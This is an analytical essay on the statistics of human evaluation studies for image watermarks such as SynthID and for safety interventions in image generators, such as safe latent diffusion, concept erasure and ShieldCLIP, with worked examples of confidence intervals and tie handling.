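When Google DeepMind launched its image watermark in August 2023, *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) described it as "imperceptible to the human eye". The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark generated images, but *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) notes that it sets no limit on how visible the marks may be, so developers have to work out an acceptable level themselves. The SynthID-Image paper by Gowal and colleagues describes two studies DeepMind uses for this, one in which its own team judges pairs of images and one in which outside raters judge single images.

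### Marks added after generation and during it

SynthID-Image adds its watermark after an image is generated, so every marked image has an exact unmarked counterpart. Researchers can also choose difficult images in advance and reuse them to test each new version of the watermark and rival methods. Gowal and colleagues chose this approach mostly because one watermark then works for every Google model, but they also believe it makes the effect on quality easier to measure. However, the watermark always changes the image slightly, whereas some watermarks added during generation provably preserve the quality of single images.

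Having an exact unmarked counterpart for each marked image makes a study more precise, even when people see only one image at a time. Suppose raters look for flaws in 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images, with five ratings for each image. They report flaws in 20 percent of ratings, and answers about the same image have a correlation of 0.3, because nearly everyone notices an obvious flaw such as a six-fingered hand. If both groups contain the same pictures, flaws that appear in both versions cancel out, and the 95 percent interval for the difference in flaw rates is about ±1.3 points. If the groups contain different pictures, as they would for many watermarks added during generation, the interval is about ±2.3 points, and the study would need roughly three times as many images to be as precise. These figures assume that the watermark affects every picture about equally and that each rater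 sees both groups equally often.

For some watermarks added during generation, people can still judge a matched pair of images, because nearly the same picture can be made without the mark. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which a final network, the decoder, turns into pixels. One watermarking method retrains only the decoder, so that every image it produces carries the mark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) compares pictures that the original and retrained decoders made from the same compressed versions. The PSNR averaged only about 30 decibels, but the scene stayed the same, and the retrained decoder had mostly changed textured areas and left plain backgrounds alone.

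Watermarks added during generation can change the scene itself. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) reports a PSNR of 37 to 38 decibels for three marks added to finished videos, and 7.9 for VideoShield, which works during generation. A PSNR of 7.9 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of about 102 levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, roughly what two unrelated videos would give. The low PSNR is a sign that VideoShield produced a different video, which may look just as good, although the paper suggests that VideoShield's changes may be more perceptible.

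*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't alter pixels. The generator makes several candidate images, eight in one test, and the software selects one whose content carries the signal. Asking people to look for watermark flaws would be pointless because the unmodified model made every candidate. The selection could still reduce variety, so the paper also tests how much images from the same prompt differ.

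Images marked with the same hidden key may resemble each other, and Gowal and colleagues call this loss of diversity "incredibly difficult to test for". A study could show participants two sets of nine images from the same prompt, one set marked with a single key and the other unmarked, and ask which set is more varied. Pairs of unmarked sets would provide the placebo rate. No published watermark study seems to have tried this with people.

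### Picking the watermarked image

During development, DeepMind's team tested most versions of the watermark on its own members. They saw a marked image and its original side by side in random order, could zoom in, and had to identify the marked one. The set of images was fairly small, and many were hand-picked because they were hard to watermark. The target was 50 percent correct, plus or minus 10 points. Gowal and colleagues consider this target hard to meet because the testers know the pattern and can see the original.

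The simplest interpretation of such a score is that people either see the mark or guess. If they see it in a share s of pairs, they are right about all of those and half of the rest, so the share of correct answers, c, is

c = s + (1 − s)/2, which gives s = 2c − 1

At 60 percent correct, the top of the target range, s is 20 percent, so a watermark could meet the target even if the team saw it in one pair out of five. Ordinary users looking at ordinary images would presumably see it much less often, but calling it "invisible" would be too strong.

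Alternatively, people may get a faint impression from every pair. In the 2-AC's model of noisy impressions, 60 percent correct corresponds to a δ of about 0.36. Results for individual pairs would help show which explanation is closer to the truth. If people are always right about a fifth of the pairs and guess on the others, the developer needs to fix the watermark on a few kinds of image. If they are right about 60 percent of the time on every pair, the watermark is slightly too strong on all the images.

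A score of 40 percent also meets the target. Over many pairs, it would mean that people see a difference but mistake the original for the marked image. If the score comes from a team that knows the pattern, chance in a small study is a more likely explanation.

The range of ±10 points is about what chance alone would produce in 95 percent of studies with 100 answers, but Gowal and colleagues give neither the number of answers nor a reason for the range. With only 100 answers, a poor watermark can pass by luck. If the team saw the mark in 30 percent of pairs and guessed on the rest, it would be right 65 percent of the time on average, but about one study in six would give 60 percent or less. If the team tested five such versions, at least one would probably pass. The remedy is to retest the chosen version on new images, with at least the 158 answers that ASTM's tables require to rule out a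 60–40 split.

### What abstaining does to 50 percent

The team added an option to abstain as the marks became harder to see. The paper doesn't explain how the team counted abstentions, so the 50 percent target is hard to interpret. Each row below shows 100 answers.

| Right / wrong / abstained | Right, of all answers | Right, of decisive answers | Right, splitting abstentions equally | Pairs in which people saw the mark |
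|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 / 10 / 80 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 18 / 2 / 80 | 18% | 90% | 58% | 16% |

The last column is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, assuming that everyone who sees the mark answers and that guesses split evenly between right and wrong. In the second row, half of all responses are right, which is exactly on target, but the other half are abstentions and none are wrong, so the mark was visible in half the pairs. The last row passes if the team splits abstentions evenly between right and wrong, and fails badly if it drops them.

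Flint's method of making everyone choose and then asking whether they guessed would avoid this problem.

### Looking for flaws in single images

Outside raters looked for artefacts in one image at a time, watermarked or unmarked, because users rarely have the original for comparison. Google's Imagen 2 made the 1,000 images, four from each prompt, at 1,536 by 1,536 pixels. The prompts covered 25 categories, including portraits, landscapes, logos, pixel art, line drawings and deliberately blurry photographs. The researchers tested SynthID-O, the version of the watermark that DeepMind offers to partners, and seven rival watermarking models. For each, they collected 5,000 ratings of marked images and 5,000 of unmarked ones. Raters trained on examples of flaws from both watermarks and image generators. The researchers also added ten dummy images with obvious flaws and excluded raters who recognised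 fewer than 70 percent of them.

SynthID-O raised the artefact rate least, followed by Meta's Video Seal 1.0, Microsoft's InvisMark and Meta's WAM. StegaStamp, an older method designed to survive printing and re-photographing, raised it most. Meta's Video Seal 0.0 and Adobe's TrustMark-Q also did poorly. The paper shows the size of these differences only in charts. Its text and tables don't give the figures for each method or the artefact rate of the unmarked images.

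Some rival watermarks did poorly, so the raters could evidently see watermark damage when there was enough of it. The dummy images alone wouldn't have shown this, because they identify raters who never report a flaw, but someone who reported a flaw in every image would get all ten right. Such raters add equally to the flaw rates for marked and unmarked images, which shrinks the difference between them.

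Gowal and colleagues explain that a rise of 5 points means the watermark created newly visible flaws in at least 5 percent of images. The share of images it damaged is probably higher, because a watermark can't raise the rate for an image in which raters already report a flaw. If raters find flaws in 20 percent of unmarked images and the watermark damages flawed and flawless images equally often, a 5-point rise means that it damaged 6.25 percent of all images (5/0.8).

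### What "no significant difference" allows

DeepMind counts a watermark as invisible if the artefact rates of marked and unmarked images don't differ significantly. The results section doesn't report whether SynthID-O met this standard. If its measured difference was zero, the study's 10,000 ratings would still be consistent with the following true differences, assuming the ratings are all independent.

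| Assumed artefact rate of unmarked images | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 5% | ±0.9 points |
| 20% | ±1.6 points |
| 50% | ±2.0 points |

These intervals are fairly narrow, and a developer with such a result could reasonably claim that the watermark raises the artefact rate by less than 2 points. At a base rate of 20 percent, a watermark that raised the artefact rate by 1 point would pass DeepMind's rule about three times in four. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and 1 percent of that total is more than a billion.

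The interval is much wider for any one kind of image. Each of the 25 categories has about 400 ratings per watermark, half for marked images, so the interval is about ±8 points at the same base rate. A watermark that spoiled one line drawing in 20 would usually go undetected. Developers can avoid some of this damage by leaving difficult images unmarked, which Gowal and colleagues say can improve the balance between quality and robustness. According to PPC Land, Google does this for some near-uniform images and flat-coloured logos. A study of what users see should leave the same images unmarked.

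Even identical artefact rates wouldn't show that a mark is invisible, because a change can be visible without looking like a flaw. If a watermark made every picture slightly warmer in colour, raters without the original would have nothing to report. Video Seal 1.0 is a likely example in the SynthID-Image paper. It came second in the single-image study, but according to a footnote that gives no figures, every method except SynthID did poorly when trained raters had to pick the marked image from a pair.

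How much such changes matter depends on who uses the images. In *Pixel Seal*, Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) argue that a change that leaves the image looking clean is less of a problem for AI-generated images, whose users never see an original, than for photographs watermarked by a professional camera.

### Why computed scores missed visible flaws

Gowal and colleagues found that Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q had good computed scores but did badly with raters. One reason is that a small, strong flaw barely affects a score averaged over the whole image. Suppose a watermark darkens a 40-by-40-pixel patch of clear sky by 20 levels in a 1,280-by-1,280 image and changes nothing else. The patch is visible, but the PSNR is about 52 decibels. A watermark that changes every pixel by a single level, which almost nobody could see, gets a worse PSNR of about 48 decibels.

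Souček and colleagues at Meta tested many of the same watermarks on 1,000 images made from DeepMind's prompts. They measured PSNR and also estimated visibility in just noticeable differences, using software trained on data from an internal user study. The last column below gives each method's rank among the eight in DeepMind's rater study.

| Method | PSNR (higher is better) | Estimated JNDs (lower is better) | Place with DeepMind's raters |
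|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 | 53.7 | 1.07 | 5th to 7th |
| TrustMark-P | 49.0 | 0.19 | 5th to 7th |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 48.7 | 0.45 | 2nd |
| InvisMark | 46.6 | 0.26 | 3rd |
| TrustMark-Q | 43.3 | 1.66 | 5th to 7th |
| WAM | 41.4 | 0.95 | 4th |

Video Seal 0.0 has by far the best PSNR. However, Souček and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop it, describe its flaws as small but "very visible" and say it can leave blobs in flat areas. *Video Seal* (2024), which introduced the method, had already warned that its flaws could annoy viewers even when PSNR was very high.

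Averaging is a weaker explanation for TrustMark-Q, whose PSNR was low on Meta's images. A more likely explanation is that TrustMark can leave waves in flat areas, where they are more visible than PSNR indicates.

The JND estimates did better, since they gave Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q the two worst scores in the table. But they also ranked TrustMark-P first, while DeepMind's raters placed it fifth at best. The two studies used different images and questions, so the rankings don't directly contradict each other. Souček and colleagues define one JND as a difference that 75 percent of observers notice, whereas Men and colleagues use 50 percent, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

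PSNR can also be too harsh. The watermarking method in *ONRW* (2026) rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model, which lowers the PSNR even though the rebuilt picture looks almost identical. A preference study of this method should compare the marked image with the true original, since users get the rebuilding and the mark together. Adding a rebuilt but unmarked version would show whether the rebuilding or the mark caused any loss. *MT-Mark* (2025) reports that the usual scores also don't fully capture subtle colour shifts that people notice.

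### Other studies with human judges

No image-watermark study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published a no-preference rate or used professional artists as judges. DeepMind's team could abstain, but the paper doesn't report how often it did. *TextSeal* reports ties, but for text rather than images. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) let 15 volunteers answer "Cannot judge", but it asked whether they could read documents with visible watermarks, not which they preferred.

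*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) tested a watermark embedded during image generation. Ten participants each saw 200 images, one at a time, and said whether each contained a watermark. Half of the images did. Participants were right 49.83 percent of the time, and the paper concludes that the watermark is imperceptible.

The correction for guessing is different here because seeing the mark helps only with the marked half of the images. If people see the mark in a share s of marked images and otherwise guess evenly, they are right in ½ + s/4 of all answers. The 95 percent interval for 2,000 independent answers reaches about 52 percent correct, so people could have seen the mark in up to about 8 percent of marked images. A result of 60 percent correct would mean they saw it in 40 percent of marked images. The study also doesn't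 show whether these participants could have recognised a stronger mark.

The same participants rated quality from 1 to 5, and the marked images scored higher (3.33 against 3.15). If the ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of about 1, this gap would be four standard errors, far more than chance would explain. But the ratings came from only ten participants, so they are not fully independent and the evidence is weaker. The marked images may also have shown nicer scenes. Still, people may prefer one group of images without suspecting that a watermark has anything to do with it.

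## Judging studies of interventions that change the picture

When safety guidance or concept erasure changes the scene, people comparing the result with the unmodified model's picture may choose the scene they prefer, even if the question is about quality. They can overlook clumsier drawing because the new scene is cheerful, or judge a well-drawn picture a failure because its subject is missing.

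### How safety guidance alters a scene

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, presented a form of safety guidance and tested it in an early study of this kind. Their method, SLD, adds a third noise prediction to the two that ordinary guidance combines. In the notation used earlier, with s for a written list of unwanted content, the sum becomes

ε̄ = ε(z) + w·[ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ]

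γ = μ·[ε(z, s) − ε(z)]

The list has 20 entries, including violence, nudity, suffering and cruelty. The factor μ sets how strongly the correction acts on each part of the image, and is zero wherever the prompt's prediction is already far enough from the unwanted one.

SLD has four settings. The weak setting starts correcting after the first 15 of about 50 passes, when the composition is largely fixed. The maximum setting corrects from the first pass and can change the whole scene. When the unmodified model would have drawn nudity, the medium setting tended to produce something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings added more clothing, such as a dress. On prompts likely to produce unwanted content, software flagged 39 percent of the unmodified model's images, compared with 29 percent at the weak setting and 9 percent at the maximum.

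### What "better or equal" leaves open

For the user study, Schramowski and colleagues used DrawBench, a general set of 200 prompts introduced with Imagen. They made ten pairs of images per prompt at each setting, with one image in each pair made with SLD and the other without. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each pair, which gave 30 decisions per prompt and 6,000 per setting for each question. The workers answered "Which image is of higher quality?" and also chose which image better represented the caption. They had the same three answer options as in the Imagen study, including "I am indifferent".

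| Setting | Quality "better or equal" | Prompt match "better or equal" | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | – | 14.4 |
| Weak | 63.7% | 60.9% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 62.4% | 59.5% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 63.1% | 59.6% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 63.6% | 60.6% | 18.8 |

Schramowski and colleagues concluded that "users even slightly prefer images generated with SLD over those without". The percentages alone can't support that conclusion because they combine answers that preferred the safer image with "indifferent" answers. At the maximum setting, 63.6 percent of answers rated the safer image better or equal, so the other 36.4 percent favoured the unmodified model. Participants preferred the safer image more often than the unmodified model's image only if fewer than 27.2 percent of answers were "indifferent".

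| If this share was indifferent | Preferred the safer image | Preferred the unmodified model's | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.6% | 36.4% | +17.2 points |
| 27.2% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 0 |
| 40% | 23.6% | 36.4% | −12.8 points |

The condition is stricter for prompt match. At the medium setting, participants chose the safer image more often than the other only if fewer than about 19 percent had no preference.

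The paper shows the three-way split only in a chart, but its appendix describes the trend. On quality, people moved from indifference to preferring the safer images as the guidance became stronger. The combined share of these two answers hardly changed, so people must have preferred the unmodified model's images in 36 to 38 percent of answers at every setting. The safer images gained only from people who would otherwise have been indifferent. A slight preference for them is therefore most plausible at the stronger settings and least certain at the weak one.

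Even at the weak setting, 36 percent of answers favoured the unmodified model, which is odd because that setting probably changed many of these pictures very little. Random answers could explain much of this. In the potato chip tests described earlier, the "better or equal" figure for two identical samples would have been about 65 percent. The figure for pictures may differ, but without placebo pairs nobody can tell how much of the 63.7 percent reflects a response to SLD.

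The screening is another reason to suspect random answers. Workers needed an approval rate above 95 percent and at least 1,000 approved tasks, which is looser than the rule Otani and colleagues used to select their fastest and least consistent group. Workers spent about 19 seconds on each pair in the quality study and earned about $5 an hour.

### Happy pets and image quality

Schramowski and colleagues assumed that the preference for SLD's images grew because stronger guidance produced more positive content, "for instance happy pets". This is plausible, since a model that avoids "suffering" and "cruelty" may well draw more contented animals. But the question was about quality, and happier content doesn't make an image better drawn. If the explanation is right, people liked the new content, and their preference could hide a decline in how well the model draws.

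FID got steadily worse as the guidance became stronger, but this is inconclusive because FID can also worsen when only the content changes.

The two effects could cancel out. For example, suppose 600 answers are about pairs in which the scene stayed the same, and 400 are about pairs in which the safer model drew a more cheerful scene.

| Type of pair | Safer image | No preference | Unmodified model's image | Net preference |
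|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene | 90 | 360 | 150 | −10 points |
| More cheerful scene | 200 | 80 | 120 | +20 points |
| All pairs | 290 | 440 | 270 | +2 points |

The overall result is slightly positive, even though the intervention made pictures worse whenever it didn't change the scene. A developer could detect this by having people outside the preference study sort the pairs by whether the scene changed, then reporting the results for changed and unchanged scenes separately.

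A control condition could test the happy-pets explanation. The developer would add "cheerful" to each prompt, generate pictures with the unmodified model, and pair them with the same model's pictures for the original prompts. Because this comparison involves no safety intervention, any advantage on "quality" would come from the mood of the scene or some other effect of the extra word. If that advantage were about as large as SLD's, there would be little reason to think that SLD improves image quality.

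### Erasing cats and testing lynxes

SLD's researchers used general prompts. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) instead tested subjects they expected erasure to damage. Their benchmark, EraseBench, checks whether removing one subject from Stable Diffusion also harms images of related subjects. For example, it tests lynxes and tigers after erasing "cat", Camille Pissarro after erasing Claude Monet, and the moon after erasing "sun".

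The next table shows how often software recognised the intended subject after three methods had erased "cat".

| Model | Cat | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| UCE | 47% | 69% | 90% | 68% | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 74% | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Receler | 5% | 12% | 27% | 15% | 100% |

Even Receler, which nearly eliminated lynxes along with cats, did not affect houses. This is probably because a model represents related words similarly. UCE, for instance, changes the weights that connect text to the image so that the erased word produces something else. This change also partly redirects words with similar representations, but the representation of "house" is too different to be affected.

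A study that uses general prompts can easily miss this kind of damage, just as an overall average can hide spoiled line drawings. If 2 percent of 200 prompts were about big cats, only four could reveal damage to images of big cats.

Amara and colleagues chose UCE for the human study because it had preserved related subjects best in their automated tests. Eleven participants from the researchers' institution each saw 50 pairs of images, one from the original model and one from the model after erasure, in random order. All the pairs showed subjects that UCE wasn't meant to erase. Participants said which image had better overall quality, which had less noticeable distortions and which matched the text label better. They could answer "Image A", "Image B" or "Neutral", and gave 1,650 answers, or 550 per question.

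The paper gives the percentages only in charts, but it describes the results for each method and question.

| Method | Overall quality | Fewer distortions | Match to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (11 participants) | Original preferred | Original preferred | Original preferred, but closer to "Neutral" |
| AdvUnlearn (9 new participants) | Original preferred | Original preferred | Original preferred |

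The original model beat UCE more clearly on distortions than on match to the label. This suggests that participants often found the right animal in both images but thought UCE's was drawn worse, since the original should have won most clearly on match if UCE had mainly made lynxes disappear. Automated results also fit this explanation. Across ten erased subjects, including cats, software recognised visually similar subjects in 85.0 percent of the original model's images and 82.7 percent of UCE's, so a developer who checked only whether the right animal appeared would have found almost no loss.

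Amara and colleagues point out that a "Neutral" answer can mean that both images were equally good or equally poor. Even the original model produced a recognisable ibex only 46 percent of the time, so some neutral answers for ibex pairs might mean that neither image showed the right animal.

The study is small, and its researchers, unlike most developers, had an incentive to find damage, because their paper argues that erasure causes it. Colleagues who knew this might have looked harder for flaws. Still, the human answers agree with the automated measures, and the damage appeared even though UCE's erasure was fairly incomplete. Software still recognised a cat in nearly half the images made from cat prompts. The results apply to subjects close to the erased one and to an old version of Stable Diffusion. They are good evidence that erasure can damage related subjects, but they don't show how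 often an ordinary user would notice.

### Comparing safety methods with each other

A newer study, *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), left the unmodified model out of its human comparisons. It retrained CLIP, a network that many image generators use to interpret prompts, so that harmful prompts would lead to harmless pictures. Twenty annotators made 1,200 comparisons between ShieldCLIP and three other safety methods, 400 for each. The researchers hid the names of the methods and randomised which side each image appeared on. Annotators said which image better avoided harmful content and which better preserved the meaning of the prompt, and they could call a tie. The results split ties equally between the two methods.

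| Compared with | ShieldCLIP's share on safety | ShieldCLIP's share on preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 88.6% | 73.8% |
| SafetyDPO | 89.8% | 77.9% |

Splitting the ties evenly doesn't put ShieldCLIP's lead in doubt. Its closest comparison was with SafeR-CLIP on preservation, where SafeR-CLIP's share was 26.2 percent. Even if that share came entirely from ties, ties would make up 52.4 percent of answers, and ShieldCLIP would have won the other 47.6 percent outright.

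The study therefore supports choosing ShieldCLIP over these three rivals. It can't show whether ShieldCLIP's pictures are worse than the unmodified model's, because the results would look the same if all four methods seriously damaged the pictures and ShieldCLIP damaged them least. The researchers' automated tests give some reason to check. When they adjusted the training to favour safety over preservation, the share of harmful images fell from 3.3 to 0.7 percent, but FID rose from 15.1 to 19.6. The version they chose produced 1.0 percent harmful images and had an FID of 17.8.

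Studies that use harmful prompts have good reason to leave out the unmodified model, since its picture may show exactly what the intervention is meant to remove. An annotator can hardly say which picture is better without deciding whether removing the harmful content makes a picture worse. Harmless prompts don't raise this problem, and a loss of quality matters most there, so a developer should compare the modified and unmodified models separately on those prompts.

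The preservation question also combined two criteria, since participants judged which image better preserved the meaning of the prompt "while remaining safe". A rival's picture could follow the prompt more closely and still lose because it contained a little blood. ShieldCLIP may therefore have won some comparisons because its pictures were safer, although Poppi and colleagues interpret the result as showing that they were more faithful to the prompt.

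### Using the original as a reference

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, present a method that estimates which words in a prompt are steering the image towards risky content and reduces their influence during generation. It works on newer generators such as FLUX. Their study kept harmful and harmless prompts separate and included the unmodified model for both.

Three annotators rated images from 100 sexual prompts and 100 harmless ones on scales from 1 to 5. Each prompt had three images, one from unmodified FLUX, one from the new method, and one from a rival erasure method called EA. For the sexual prompts, annotators rated only how sexual the image was. The average rating fell from 3.70 with unmodified FLUX to 2.39 with the new method. For the harmless prompts, they rated quality, match to the prompt, and similarity to the unmodified FLUX image.

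| Harmless prompts | Quality | Match to prompt | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.53 | 4.70 | – |
| New method | 4.55 | 4.66 | 3.52 |
| EA | 4.46 | 4.60 | 3.11 |

The new method's images scored about the same as the originals for quality but only 3.52 for similarity, so annotators could evidently see that many pictures had changed. Asking only which image was better would not have revealed this. Replacing the swimsuit with a summer dress, as in the earlier example, is the same kind of change.

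The quality result is also fairly precise. The published standard deviations give a 95 percent interval of about −0.10 to +0.14 points for the difference in quality, assuming the 100 prompts are independent. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of annotators, and three people can't represent a product's users. The scores are also close to the top of the scale. If annotators gave many of the originals a 5, a better image could not have scored higher, and a barely noticeable flaw might not have lowered the score.

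The new method clearly scored higher than EA, but its similarity score of 3.52 is hard to interpret because the study had no reference pairs. It could have included pairs of identical images, which should score close to 5, and pairs the unmodified model generated from different seeds, which would show how people rate an ordinary change of scene. If the different-seed pairs also scored about 3.5, the intervention would be changing harmless pictures about as much as a new seed does.

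The harmless prompts came from COCO, the general collection used in the Imagen study. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method is more likely to make images match their prompts less well when the subject is closer to risky content, as in some pictures of people. Prompts about swimmers, statues and medical illustrations would have tested that, as EraseBench did with lynxes. Using such prompts with this study's separate ratings would make a stronger design than either study had.

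### When a flaw looks like harm

Even when a study asks about harm and image quality separately, people's judgements of one can still affect the other. For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people on Prolific to rate how harmful images were to themselves and to others. The 1,000 images came from prompts designed to make generators produce harmful content. The instructions didn't mention image quality, but participants repeatedly brought it up in their 5,372 comments. Many described distorted faces as disturbing. One person thought a distorted face was "indicative of pain", while another dismissed the distortion in a different picture as harmless.

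Images also seemed more harmful when they didn't match the prompt, and knowing the prompt could change what people thought they saw. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Annotators mostly explained their ratings by saying the image was violent, but some commented that the description said it was paint. A safety study that hides the prompt may therefore get different answers from one that shows it.

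These comments show that quality can affect judgements of safety. They don't show how large the effect is, because Wang and colleagues didn't vary the quality of an image while keeping its content the same. Participants also commented on only about 17 percent of the images they rated, and a third of the participants left no comments. The best evidence here that content also affects judgements of quality is the happy-pets explanation, which nobody tested.

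The ShieldCLIP results may reflect this effect. On harmful prompts from the same dataset, classifiers flagged fewer than 8 percent of the images from each of the four methods. If annotators had called a tie whenever the classifiers flagged neither image, each rival would have received about 46 percent or more on safety after the ties were split, but the rivals received between 10 and 12 percent. Annotators may have noticed unpleasant details that the classifiers did not flag. They may also have called the picture they liked better the safer one.

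A small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take harmless pictures, distort a face or a hand in each, and ask one group to rate the harm in the originals and another to rate it in the distorted versions. If the distorted versions scored as more harmful, this would show that an erasure method that draws faces badly can look unsafe even when nothing harmful remains. In the main study, one group should judge safety and another should judge quality.

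### Questions to ask of any such study

1. **Did people compare the safer model with the unmodified one on harmless prompts?** A win over another safety method doesn't show that nothing was lost.
2. **Were some prompts close to the blocked subject?** Their results should appear separately.
3. **How much did the intervention remove at the setting people judged?** A method that removes almost nothing will pass any test of quality. The safety and quality figures need to come from the same setting.
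4. **How often did the scene change?** Both versions should have used the same seeds.
5. **Did participants judge flaws, appeal, prompt match and closeness to the original separately?** If they answered one overall question, a more pleasant subject may explain a good result.
6. **Does the report give all three counts for every setting and question?** A "better or equal" percentage needs at least the share of indifferent answers beside it.
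7. **How did people answer when nothing had changed?** The study needs placebo pairs, and ideally some pairs that the unmodified model made from different seeds.
8. **Did different people judge safety and quality, and could they see the prompt?** Both choices can change the answers.
9. **How many harmless requests produced no picture?** The preference result leaves them out.
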